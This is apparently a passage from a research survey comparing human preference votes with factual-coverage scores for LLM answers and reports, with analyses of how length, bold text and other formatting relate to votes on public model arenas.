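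The explanations at least describe real features of the answers. Xu and colleagues removed the labels "Answer A" and "Answer B" from the experts' explanations and had the language model T5 fill them in from the question and the two answers. The largest version restored the labels correctly 76% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 28% when Xu and colleagues swapped the two answers, as expected if the explanations refer to what is in the answers. But an explanation that a rater made up after choosing could also pass this test if it described the answers correctly.

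Stated reasons are probably most reliable when they concern something the rater had to work out, like the missing genetics in the baldness answers. An expert who can name an omitted cause has plainly noticed it, whatever else influenced the choice. "Easy to understand" is harder to interpret because it may describe a quality the rater wanted in an answer, or a feeling that also made the answer seem more accurate and complete. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change how an answer reads while keeping its facts the same, then ask raters about its accuracy and completeness as well as their preference.

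## Studies that measured preference and coverage on the same outputs

Several research groups have collected overall preferences for a set of texts and also measured how complete each text was. They used the texts unaltered, so the more complete text in a pair might also be longer or better organised. Agreement between the two measures therefore can't show that raters chose a text for its facts, but the comparisons show how often the measures disagree. In most of the data, raters tended to prefer the more complete text. In some pairs they had a clear favourite although both texts seemed equally complete, and in two studies they favoured the less complete texts.

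### Agreement in Search Arena

The largest comparison is the nugget analysis by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, which covers 5,103 single-question votes, or battles, from Search Arena. Visitors chose a winner in 3,475 battles, called both answers good in about 20% of all battles, and called both bad in about 11%. GPT-4.1 generated an average of 12.5 nuggets per battle and labeled which ones each answer supported.

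Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues count a battle as a nugget tie if the two answers' nugget scores differ by no more than 0.07. When visitors chose answer A, it also had the higher score in 938 of 1,714 battles (54.7%). When they chose answer B, it had the higher score in 924 of 1,761 (52.5%). Because ties are possible, a coin flip is the wrong baseline for these rates. By subtraction from the study's totals, 796 of the battles with a human winner were nugget ties, and the losing answer had the higher score in another 817.

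The score matched the visitor's choice in 53.6% of these battles. A score unrelated to the votes that produced as many ties would have matched in about 38.5%. In the 2,679 battles where the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.07, the higher-scoring answer won 69.5% of the time.

The 0.07 threshold is roughly the value of one fact. In a battle with 12 nuggets, an answer that fully supports one more nugget than its rival scores 1/12, or 0.083, higher, which counts as a win. Partial support for one more nugget adds 0.042, which counts as a tie. With 15 nuggets, one more fully supported nugget adds 0.067, which is also a tie. A wider threshold would turn some matches and some opposite verdicts into ties, lowering both rates, and a narrower one would raise both. The 54.7% therefore isn't directly comparable to an agreement rate that uses a different rule for ties.

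Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that most evenly split the battles visitors had called ties into wins for A, wins for B and nugget ties. This avoids favouring either side, but it means that one answer had a clearly higher nugget score in roughly two-thirds of the human ties. Visitors may have missed the difference or not cared about it, or the automatic scores may have been wrong. Since automatic nugget scores are less reliable on single questions, some of the 817 opposite verdicts probably result from scoring errors.

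The share of opposite verdicts ranged from 9% for harmful requests to 19% for ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous case, a visitor typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The visitor preferred the second, but the first had the higher nugget score. Both were reasonable readings of the question, and no list of facts could have shown which one the visitor meant.

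Most of the differences between question types are small. The rate of opposite verdicts was 15% for questions that call for a lot of knowledge and 19% for ambiguous questions, but only 196 questions were ambiguous, so the gap could easily be chance. These percentages include battles that visitors called a tie, where an opposite verdict is impossible. The rate was 16% across all battles and 23.5% across those in which the visitor picked a winner.

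Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 read both answers and choose the better one, without using nuggets. For the battles with a human winner, the two methods compare as follows:

| Result | Nugget score | GPT-4.1's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the visitor | 1,862 (53.6%) | 2,298 (66.1%) |
| Opposite winner | 817 (23.5%) | 1,102 (31.7%) |
| Tie | 796 (22.9%) | 75 (2.2%) |

GPT-4.1 matched more votes mainly because it almost never called a tie. When it chose a side, it matched the visitor's vote 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than the nugget score did. This comparison favors the nugget score because it excludes battles in which coverage was nearly equal, which were probably the hardest to judge.

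Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues start from the idea that people prefer answers with more facts, and consider these results strong for a method that looks at only one factor. They also note that fluency, organisation, headings, tables and how an answer presents its citations could affect votes. An answer with more facts may well have more of these features.

The nuggets are also less independent of the answers than an assessor's key would be. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the two answers and from web pages that the systems had found, so an answer that made more claims could add more of them to the key. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used only the answers, the match with human winners hardly changed, at 54.8% and 52.4% with a tie threshold of 0.1. The score may therefore measure how much of the two answers' combined content each one contains, which isn't quite the same as how much it covers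 of what a good answer should contain.

### Emergency physicians with the patient's notes

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, gave their raters the evidence along with the texts, whereas Search Arena visitors who want to check a claim have to find their own. The texts were "one-liners", single sentences in which an emergency physician sums up a patient's history and reason for coming in. For each of 99 patients, a reviewer compared the one-liner from the patient's chart with one that GPT-4o had written from earlier hospital notes. The 21 reviewers, all emergency physicians, did not know which was which. They could consult all the notes available to GPT-4o, about 5,600 words per patient.

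Presentation could affect the choice less than usual. Both summaries were one sentence long, and Golchini and colleagues had given GPT-4o a guide to medical abbreviations, partly so that its style would not reveal which summary it had written.

Reviewers preferred GPT-4o's summary for 50 patients and the physician's for 38, and called 11 pairs equal. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave GPT-4o's summaries an average of 4.18 for accuracy and 3.69 for completeness, compared with 3.40 and 3.25 for the physicians'. Both the preferences and the ratings favored GPT-4o, but the preference was less clear. Excluding ties, reviewers preferred GPT-4o's summary in 56.8% of pairs, and the 95% confidence interval (46.4% to 66.7%) includes an even split.

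The reviewers' comments are better evidence that facts affected their choices. Factual reliability was one of the main themes in their 55 comments. One reviewer disliked a summary because it wrongly described a patient as being on oxygen. Another chose GPT-4o's because it had no invented medical history, and added that "accuracy matters even if incomplete". Some preferred a physician's summary because it included a detail that changed the likely diagnosis, such as chest pain alongside abdominal pain. To give reasons like these, reviewers must have compared the summary with the notes or thought about what the detail meant for the patient. The reviewer who mentioned invented history was willing to accept a less complete summary to avoid a false one, so preference can depend on accuracy without depending on coverage.

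GPT-4o had an advantage in this comparison. The physicians had examined and talked to their patients, so their one-liners could contain true information that was missing from the notes, and reviewers could have mistaken it for an error. Golchini and colleagues say their effect sizes are probably upper bounds for this reason. A single reviewer gave both the preference and the ratings for each pair, so a halo effect could have made them agree more. The human data in *CompareDR* (2026) have the same limitation, because one reviewer chose a winner for each of 80 pairs of research reports, both overall and on five dimensions.

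### Answers that seemed equally complete

If raters prefer one of two texts that contain the same facts, something other than coverage must explain the choice. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected data close to this case while testing a way to repair incomplete answers. They trained a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, to mark sentences that leave something out and explain what is missing. Another Llama 2 model then used those comments to rewrite the answer.

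Three annotators compared original and rewritten answers to about 50 questions from each of three collections. HaluQuestQA is the group's own set of questions from Reddit, and ELI5 is an older set from the same site. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that need more than one answer, such as "Who played Batman?" The annotators chose which answer was better overall and which was more comprehensive, meaning that it addressed all parts of the question more fully.

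| Questions | Rewritten answer more comprehensive | Tie on comprehensiveness | Rewritten answer better overall | Agreement on overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 100% | 0% | 92% | 0.31 |
| ASQA | 18% | 82% | 60% | 0.02 |
| ELI5 | 62% | 38% | 100% | 0.61 |

The original answer was never more comprehensive than the rewritten one. On ASQA, annotators called 82% of the pairs equally comprehensive but preferred the rewritten answer by 60% to 40%. This is weak evidence of a preference without a difference in coverage, because the split is 30 questions to 20, and 50 coin flips would give a result at least that uneven about one time in five. The agreement score of 0.02 is also close to what chance would produce, if it is Krippendorff's alpha, which Sachdeva and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. They suspect that annotators found it hard to choose because the questions were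 ambiguous.

The nine ASQA pairs in which the rewritten answer was more comprehensive may account for the whole difference. If the annotators preferred the rewritten answer in all nine, they would have split 21 to 20 on the other 41. They did choose between equally comprehensive answers, but there is no sign that they consistently favoured the rewritten ones.

The result is stronger on ELI5, where annotators judged 19 of the 50 pairs equally comprehensive and preferred the rewritten answer in all 19. If each of the three annotators had chosen the rewritten answer every time, they would have agreed perfectly. They did not, so the 100% must pool their judgments in some way. Even so, a 19 to 0 result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

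Presentation may not have decided those 19 choices. Sachdeva and colleagues told annotators to base the overall choice on accuracy, relevance, completeness, the usefulness of examples and references, and whether an answer addressed any false assumption in the question. They also suggested considering whether an answer was concise, well structured and easy to follow. Accuracy probably explains some of the choices. TIGERScore, an automatic error detector, found errors in 22.9% of the original ELI5 answers but only 3.8% of the rewritten ones. At that rate, four or five of the 19 originals would have contained an error, so relevance, examples, structure and clarity would have to explain most of the choices.

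Comprehensiveness is also a looser measure than factual coverage. Nobody counted facts, and two answers can both address every part of a question even if one contains more facts. Sachdeva and colleagues' examples of incomplete answers include some that lack an illustration or a clear logical flow, which are partly matters of presentation.

In a larger comparison from the same paper, experts in seven fields compared GPT-4's answers to 698 Reddit questions with the answers Reddit users had voted highest. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time, although both sets of answers scored high on factuality and relevance. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's fluent and persuasive style was part of the reason, but they did not test the effect of style separately, and they report that GPT-4 also did better on the qualities they measured. GPT-4 had the higher overall score in every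 field, but that score includes the experts' preference, so it can't independently explain that preference.

### A reversal at TREC 2026

The clearest case of raters preferring the less complete text comes from the TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation. In 2026, NIST also had assessors judge reports side by side, so preference and coverage could be compared on the same reports.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems from a team based at RMIT University in Melbourne. Each system searched a large collection of web documents and wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 topics. Assessors compared reports from two of the seven, owa-glm5 and sol-research-first, with those of other systems. The first uses GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the second uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

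The first batch of official results included 17 topics. People wrote the coverage rubrics, and GPT-6.1 Sol marked which items each report fully supported. The system owa-glm5 covered 0.821 of all items, and sol-research-first covered 0.887. On vital items alone, the systems covered 0.853 and 0.892, respectively.

Assessors preferred owa-glm5 by a wide margin, giving it a Bradley–Terry rating of 1212.8, against 1062.7 for sol-research-first. If these ratings use the chess scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, owa-glm5 should win about 70% of direct comparisons with sol-research-first.

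owa-glm5 also had the better record on 13 of the 17 topics. These records cover each system's results against its opponents, so owa-glm5 didn't necessarily win 13 direct contests. Zendel and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each topic's difference to see how often chance alone would produce an average gap as large as the real one (p = 0.006). This test accounts for the size of each difference. A simple count of 13 topics against 4 would give a p-value of about 0.05.

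The contrast was sharpest on topic 68, about school safety. sol-research-first covered 0.833 of all items, the highest score of any system in the track, but won six comparisons, lost six and tied two. owa-glm5 covered only 0.333 but won 13 comparisons and lost one. These scores would fit a rubric of six items, with sol-research-first's report containing five and owa-glm5's containing two. With so few items, a report could easily contain much useful material that earned no credit.

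The evidence that assessors preferred owa-glm5 is stronger than the evidence that its coverage was lower. The coverage gap across all items was less than seven percentage points over 17 topics, and a model determined what counted as support. A cautious conclusion is that assessors strongly preferred a system that had no advantage in coverage and probably had a small disadvantage.

### Length and reading difficulty on the 17 topics

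Zendel and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the reports read. Those by owa-glm5 averaged 805 words and those by sol-research-first 951. They also compared Flesch–Kincaid grades, which estimate the number of years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average grade was 15.7 for owa-glm5 and 22.2 for sol-research-first, and owa-glm5 had the lower grade on every topic. Sentences averaged 21.8 words in owa-glm5's reports and 34.9 in sol-research-first's. Multiplied by 0.39, that difference in sentence length accounts for about 5.1 of the 6.5 grades between them.

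The preference margin for owa-glm5 was not clearly larger on the topics where its reports were easiest to read by comparison, though it might have been if easier reading had caused the preference. The rank correlation with the preference margin was 0.27 (p = 0.30) for the readability gap and −0.15 (p = 0.56) for length. With only 17 topics, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

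Readability also can't be separated from anything else that always differed between the two systems, because owa-glm5 was easier to read every time. More topics of the same kind would not solve this. Zendel and colleagues mention structure, tone and the handling of uncertainty as examples of such differences. They call readability a plausible contributor, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

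### The second batch and another team's results

On a second batch of 25 topics, the preference reversed, with sol-research-first rated 1124.7 and owa-glm5 rated 1049.0, but the topic-by-topic difference was not significant (p = 0.110). In this batch, assessors wrote nuggets from source documents before they compared the reports. Writing the nuggets first may have drawn their attention to missing facts, much as marking errors before giving an overall score seemed to affect raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

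But the topics and the gap in coverage changed along with the procedure. On vital items, sol-research-first led by 0.039 in the first batch and by 0.134 on the assessors' nuggets in the second. Assessors who cared equally about coverage in both batches would have had more reason to choose sol-research-first in the second.

A software failure also hurt owa-glm5. On topic 65, about the rules for using AI in hiring, it drafted a 922-word report. In the review step, the model was supposed to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest, but it returned only the corrected sentence, and the program accepted those 21 words as the whole report. That version scored zero for coverage and lost all eight comparisons. Leaving out this topic would reduce sol-research-first's lead on all items from 0.097 to about 0.06, close to its lead in the first batch.

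To test the effect of writing nuggets first, the organisers would need two groups of assessors to compare the same reports, with only one group writing nuggets beforehand.

Results from another team put the reversal in perspective. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, describe a system called DMLabRAGMerge that extracts single claims from documents, turns each into a sentence and adds sentences until the report is nearly full. The scores below are for all rubric items in the first batch and all of the assessors' nuggets in the second:

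| System | Coverage, batch 1 | Preference rating, batch 1 | Coverage, batch 2 | Preference rating, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owa-glm5 | 0.821 | 1212.8 | 0.605 | 1049.0 |
| sol-research-first | 0.887 | 1062.7 | 0.702 | 1124.7 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 0.593 | 975 | 0.481 | 940 |

DMLabRAGMerge had the lowest coverage and the lowest preference rating of the three systems in both batches. Only the two systems with higher coverage changed order. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with assessors noticing large differences in coverage and deciding on other grounds when the differences are small.

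Even DMLabRAGMerge's low ratings could be due to missing facts, poor organisation or both. Its reports averaged 996 words, close to the limit, yet they covered less than the median system in the track. Irankhah and colleagues say that the system's way of adding sentences can produce a list of facts with weak transitions, and they warn that a strategy designed to score well on nuggets may not win side-by-side comparisons.

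### Automatic comparisons of the RMIT systems

None of the RMIT team's automatic tests before submission predicted the result of the first batch. On two sets of 15 practice topics, a model that graded reports against detailed criteria gave owa-glm5 average scores of 1.467 and 1.333 out of 3. Systems based on GPT-5.6 scored between 1.867 and 2.333.

Zendel and colleagues also used models to compare reports in pairs, and the results depended heavily on which model did the judging. When three versions of GPT-5.6 compared one of the team's systems with a baseline from the organisers on the same 20 topics, the system's win rate was 17.5% with Sol, 25.0% with Terra and 45.0% with Luna. Some of the competing systems used these same models to write their reports, so the judges were not equally independent of the reports they judged.

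The order of the reports mattered too. Against a simpler GPT-5.6 system, sol-research-first won 37.7% of the non-tied contests when its report came first and 76.7% when it came second. Showing each pair in both orders can balance out this effect, but the result still depends on the choice of judge. Preferences from model judges can therefore differ considerably even when the reports are identical.

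### General practitioners and superfluous detail

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, found another reversal in general practice, this time with human ratings of both qualities. Seven doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, and GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors from the group then rated both summaries and could check them against the full record.

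The doctors' summaries got a higher overall rating than GPT-4's (7.39 vs. 7.00 out of 10, p = 0.02), although raters thought GPT-4's were less likely to omit important information. Raters noted about as many inaccuracies in both sets, and more of them said they understood GPT-4's summaries, so neither accuracy nor ease of reading explains the doctors' higher rating.

The large difference was in unnecessary detail. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of cases for the doctors' summaries but only 40.5% for GPT-4's. A doctor with a few minutes before a patient comes in has good reason to prefer a summary that leaves more out. A coverage score without a length penalty would not reflect this difference.

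Some of the 0.39-point difference may come from doctors favouring work they recognised as a colleague's. The raters were co-authors of the study and had written the competing summaries among themselves. They were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 89.8% of the time. Shemtob and colleagues didn't design the study to separate favouritism from a dislike of padding.

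## How strongly formatting is associated with votes

The RMIT team compared only two systems on 17 topics, so it could not separate readability from the other differences between the reports. Public arenas have hundreds of models and up to millions of votes, so analysts can compare many pairs of answers that differ in length or formatting while controlling for which models wrote them. The usual method is style control, which adds measured differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. The associations it finds are modest for a single vote but large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

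### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran at the time. An analyst starts by counting the headers, lists, bold phrases and tokens in each answer (tokens are the short chunks of text that models process). The next step is to compare the two answers on each count. LMSYS used a relative difference:

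(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Suppose answer A has 300 tokens and four bold phrases, and answer B has 200 tokens and no bold. The length difference is 100/500, or 0.2, and the bold difference is 4/4, or 1. Dividing by the two answers' total means that 20 extra tokens give a difference of 0.33 when the other answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when it has 500. It also means that when only one answer has bold text, the difference is always 1, whether that answer has one bold phrase or forty.

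The analyst then standardises each difference, so that 1 means one standard deviation more than the other answer, and adds the results to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here a and b are the two ratings, as in the plain model. Each z is a standardised difference, and each γ is a coefficient. The regression estimates the coefficients and the ratings together from the votes. If every γ were 0, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

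A coefficient γ is the change in the log odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, so e^γ is the factor by which the odds change. A γ of 0.174 gives a factor of 1.19, which analysts report as 19% higher win odds. In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3% (1.19/2.19), and 11% higher odds raise it to 52.6%. The same factor adds less in a lopsided contest. A model with an 80% chance of winning has odds of 4, and raising those odds by 19% increases its chance to only 82.6%.

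Small shifts like these matter to rankings because a model's style changes little from one battle to the next. On the chess scale, 19% higher odds correspond to about 30 points and 11% to about 18. A model that always used one standard deviation more bold text than its opponents would lose roughly that much when the analyst controls for bold. On 22 November 2026, only 26 points separated the first model from the tenth on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena.

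### Chatbot Arena from 2024 to 2026

In the first results, from August 2024, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56.2%. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) would each raise it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the coefficient for bold rose to 0.056. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so without length in the regression, the coefficients for lists and bold include part of length's association with votes.

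Controlling for length and Markdown (the markup that models use for headers, lists and bold) changed several models' ranks. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS called the Markdown effects "second order", which is a fair description of the coefficients, but Markdown still affected some ranks. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, and adding the Markdown features raised it to 10th.

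All of these models are long out of date, but the main caveat LMSYS gave at the time still applies to the method. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and may also be right more often, so some of the association between length and votes could come from better answers. LMSYS said it was looking forward to running randomised trials to address this.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the arena (by then called LMArena), added emoji and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The emoji coefficient was practically zero (−0.004). The tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, while the length coefficient stayed at 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7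 rose.

The raw win rates suggest a stronger effect, but they don't account for length or for which models wrote the replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Unexpectedly, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

Tone can vary with content, as in one of LMArena's own examples of a negative tone. The user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The reply first tells the user that there was no need to specify that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. Anyone who voted against that reply may have done so because it was wrong, but the regression would count the vote as evidence about tone.

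Style control is now standard on Arena, which publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because the effects of style there differed from those in ordinary chat.

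In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into one-to-one chats, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression to correct for each bias. Correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length or formatting, because position doesn't affect the quality of an answer, while a longer or better organised answer may be better.

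### Length, Markdown and waiting time in Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally asks users to compare a reply from their current model with one from another model, without naming either. Scale AI controlled for differences in token count, Markdown elements and loading time.

Users tended to prefer answers that were longer and more heavily formatted. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gaps that large are extreme, and these raw win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both usually wrote long answers, and controlling for length alone moved Pro from 1st to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th.

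OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers in Markdown through the API that Scale AI used, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Both models tended to rank low. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, but it was 9th again when the regression also controlled for length and loading time. An instruction to use Markdown might have changed the answers without making the model any more capable, so part of o3's low rank may have come from how it was configured.

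Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but allows that the regression may leave out another explanation, such as slower answers being better. Similarly, voters may treat formatting as a sign of quality, or better answers may actually tend to have more of it. Scale AI nevertheless presents its controlled ranking as closer to the models' core capabilities.

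### 137,113 French votes

The most detailed analysis so far uses data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied votes from the arena's July 2026 data release in which the user had picked a winner. Their formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles between 116 models. In about 11% of the conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so the researchers reconstructed the text on screen at the time of the vote and measured only that.

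They fitted each of five formatting features alone, then all five together, and then all five along with length and seven measures of language. Every version also included the identity of the models. The figures are changes in win odds per standard deviation:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
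| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Bold text has the strongest association in every column, but the size of that association depends heavily on the other variables in the regression. With more bold text, a response's estimated chance of winning an otherwise even contest is 55.9% in the first column, 54.3% in the second and 52.6% in the third. The association with lists falls to 1.7% in the last column and is not statistically significant. That column uses only the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop for bold, because the estimate on those same battles was 20.4% before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

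Bold text, headers, lists and length tend to occur together, so the regression has to divide one shared association among them. The smaller estimates in the last column are therefore not necessarily the true effects, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the estimates in any column as each feature's own contribution.

Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote. The association was stronger for short answers, at 44.6% per standard deviation for answers below the median length and 6.3% for those above it. Whether people prefer longer or shorter answers can also depend on the reader and the task.

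The strongest positive association in the full regression was with variety of vocabulary, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, which makes it almost independent of total length. They do not call this a preference for rich vocabulary, because an answer that covers more specific topics also uses more different words, so the measure may partly reflect content. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, reduced the estimate only to 13.3%.

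Readability scores added little. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which the RMIT team had considered as an explanation for its reversal, was associated with 3.7% lower odds per standard deviation, but this isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The formula was designed for English, but a French one was no more strongly associated with votes (−0.8%). Among the measures of sentence structure, only the share of long sentences kept a significant association (−3.6%). These results are evidence against a general preference for easy text among arena users, but they come mostly from ordinary chat, and assessors reading 900-word reports may be more sensitive to sentence length.

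Much of the raw association between style and votes comes from differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the models' identities, the full regression's estimate was 29.1% instead of 11.0% for bold, and 23.7% instead of 2.3% for mean sentence length. Models that win often also tend to have particular habits of style, so leaving out their identities inflates the estimates for those habits.

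All these measures are of limited use for predicting a single vote. A regression on the models' identities and the five formatting features correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language measures raised it to 64.2%.

### Conversations, subjects and tasks

The association between bold text and votes depended on how many exchanges came before the vote. In the formatting-only analysis, bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds after two or more. For a response with a 50% chance of winning, those increases correspond to chances of 56.5% and 51.8%. When the analysis also included length and language, the increases in odds were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association between varied vocabulary and votes hardly changed with the number of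 exchanges.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose that bold text helps a reader find an answer's main points when the reader has little else to judge by. Later in a conversation, the reader has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This is only a hypothesis, because users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different aims or harder questions.

Bold had a positive association in all 14 subject areas with enough votes to analyse, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The order of the subjects is unreliable because the smaller groups have wide margins of error. Among types of task, bold went with 34.7% higher odds for summaries and 38.9% for advice. For translations the estimate was negative (−11.8%), though its interval included zero. Bold is of little use in a translation unless the original had it. Code blocks had a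 near-zero association on average, but they went with 13.1% higher odds in coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. The task categories are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, did not validate the sorting, and left about a third of the requests in "other".

The data don't identify users, so a few people who vote often and like bold text could influence the results more than the margins of error allow for, and a larger sample would not fix this. The results did hold up when Zilinskas and colleagues kept only battles between randomly chosen models. In the full regression on those battles, bold text was associated with 12.4% higher odds of winning.

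### Adjusted rankings and capability benchmarks

Controlling for formatting alone changed the Compar:IA ratings little overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between raw and adjusted ratings. But Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When length and language were also controlled for, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

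The live Compar:IA leaderboard, which uses its own version of style control by default, showed even larger shifts on 27 July 2026. Turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but they would be judging it by their existing opinions of those models. The adjusted order also still had some surprises, with the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite staying in 4th place while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

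Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removed only a bias unrelated to capability, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks better than the raw one does. They used rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
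|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement on all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences is statistically clear on its own. The fact that all seven fell is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several of the comparisons.

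The comparisons also differ in precision. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. For ARC-AGI-2, with only ten models, the interval runs from −0.367 to +0.209, which rules out very little. The Epoch index doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, the two models that moved furthest in the live examples, so it provides no evidence on whether those moves were improvements.

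Even a clear fall in agreement would have been hard to interpret. Newer models may be more capable and use more formatting, for instance because their developers trained them on human preferences. Formatting would then be associated with capability even if it didn't help readers, and removing its effect from the ranking would lower the correlation with benchmarks. The benchmarks also consist largely of difficult problems in science, mathematics and programming, whereas the largest group of tasks in the French data was requests for explanations. None of the benchmarks measures factual coverage, so the comparison doesn't show whether either ranking better identifies the models that include the most relevant facts.

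Adjusting for formatting, by contrast, raised the correlation with LMArena's rankings in all four comparisons. The largest increase, from 0.701 to 0.773, was with LMArena's style-controlled French ranking. Two arenas would be expected to agree more after making similar corrections, and these differences were not statistically clear either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side to measure how much each model's position depends on presentation.

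### Bias or signal

At least three explanations fit an association between bold text and votes. Bold text may sway voters without helping them, it may help them by making the facts easier to find, or it may have no effect on votes and simply be more common in answers with better content. All three produce the same pattern of votes, and more than one may apply.

The third explanation can be written as a rough formula. If the regression leaves out the quality of the content, then approximately

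estimated γ = effect of bold + (effect of better content × how much better the content is when there is more bold)

The 11% in the full Compar:IA regression corresponds to a γ of about 0.104. Suppose each extra relevant fact adds 0.4 to the log odds, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 60%, and answers with one standard deviation more bold text contain 0.26 more relevant facts on average, or about one extra fact in every four pairs. The second part of the formula is then 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.104, which accounts for all of γ, so bold itself has no effect. If models instead used more bold in answers with fewer relevant facts, its true effect would be larger than 11%.

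Including the models' identities in the regression solves only part of this problem. It accounts for stable differences between models, such as one writing good, heavily formatted answers and another writing poor, plain ones, but a single model may also use more bold when it has more to say. Analysts could add the difference in the answers' coverage scores to the regression. Automatic nugget scores are unreliable on single questions, though, so some of the difference in content would remain uncontrolled.

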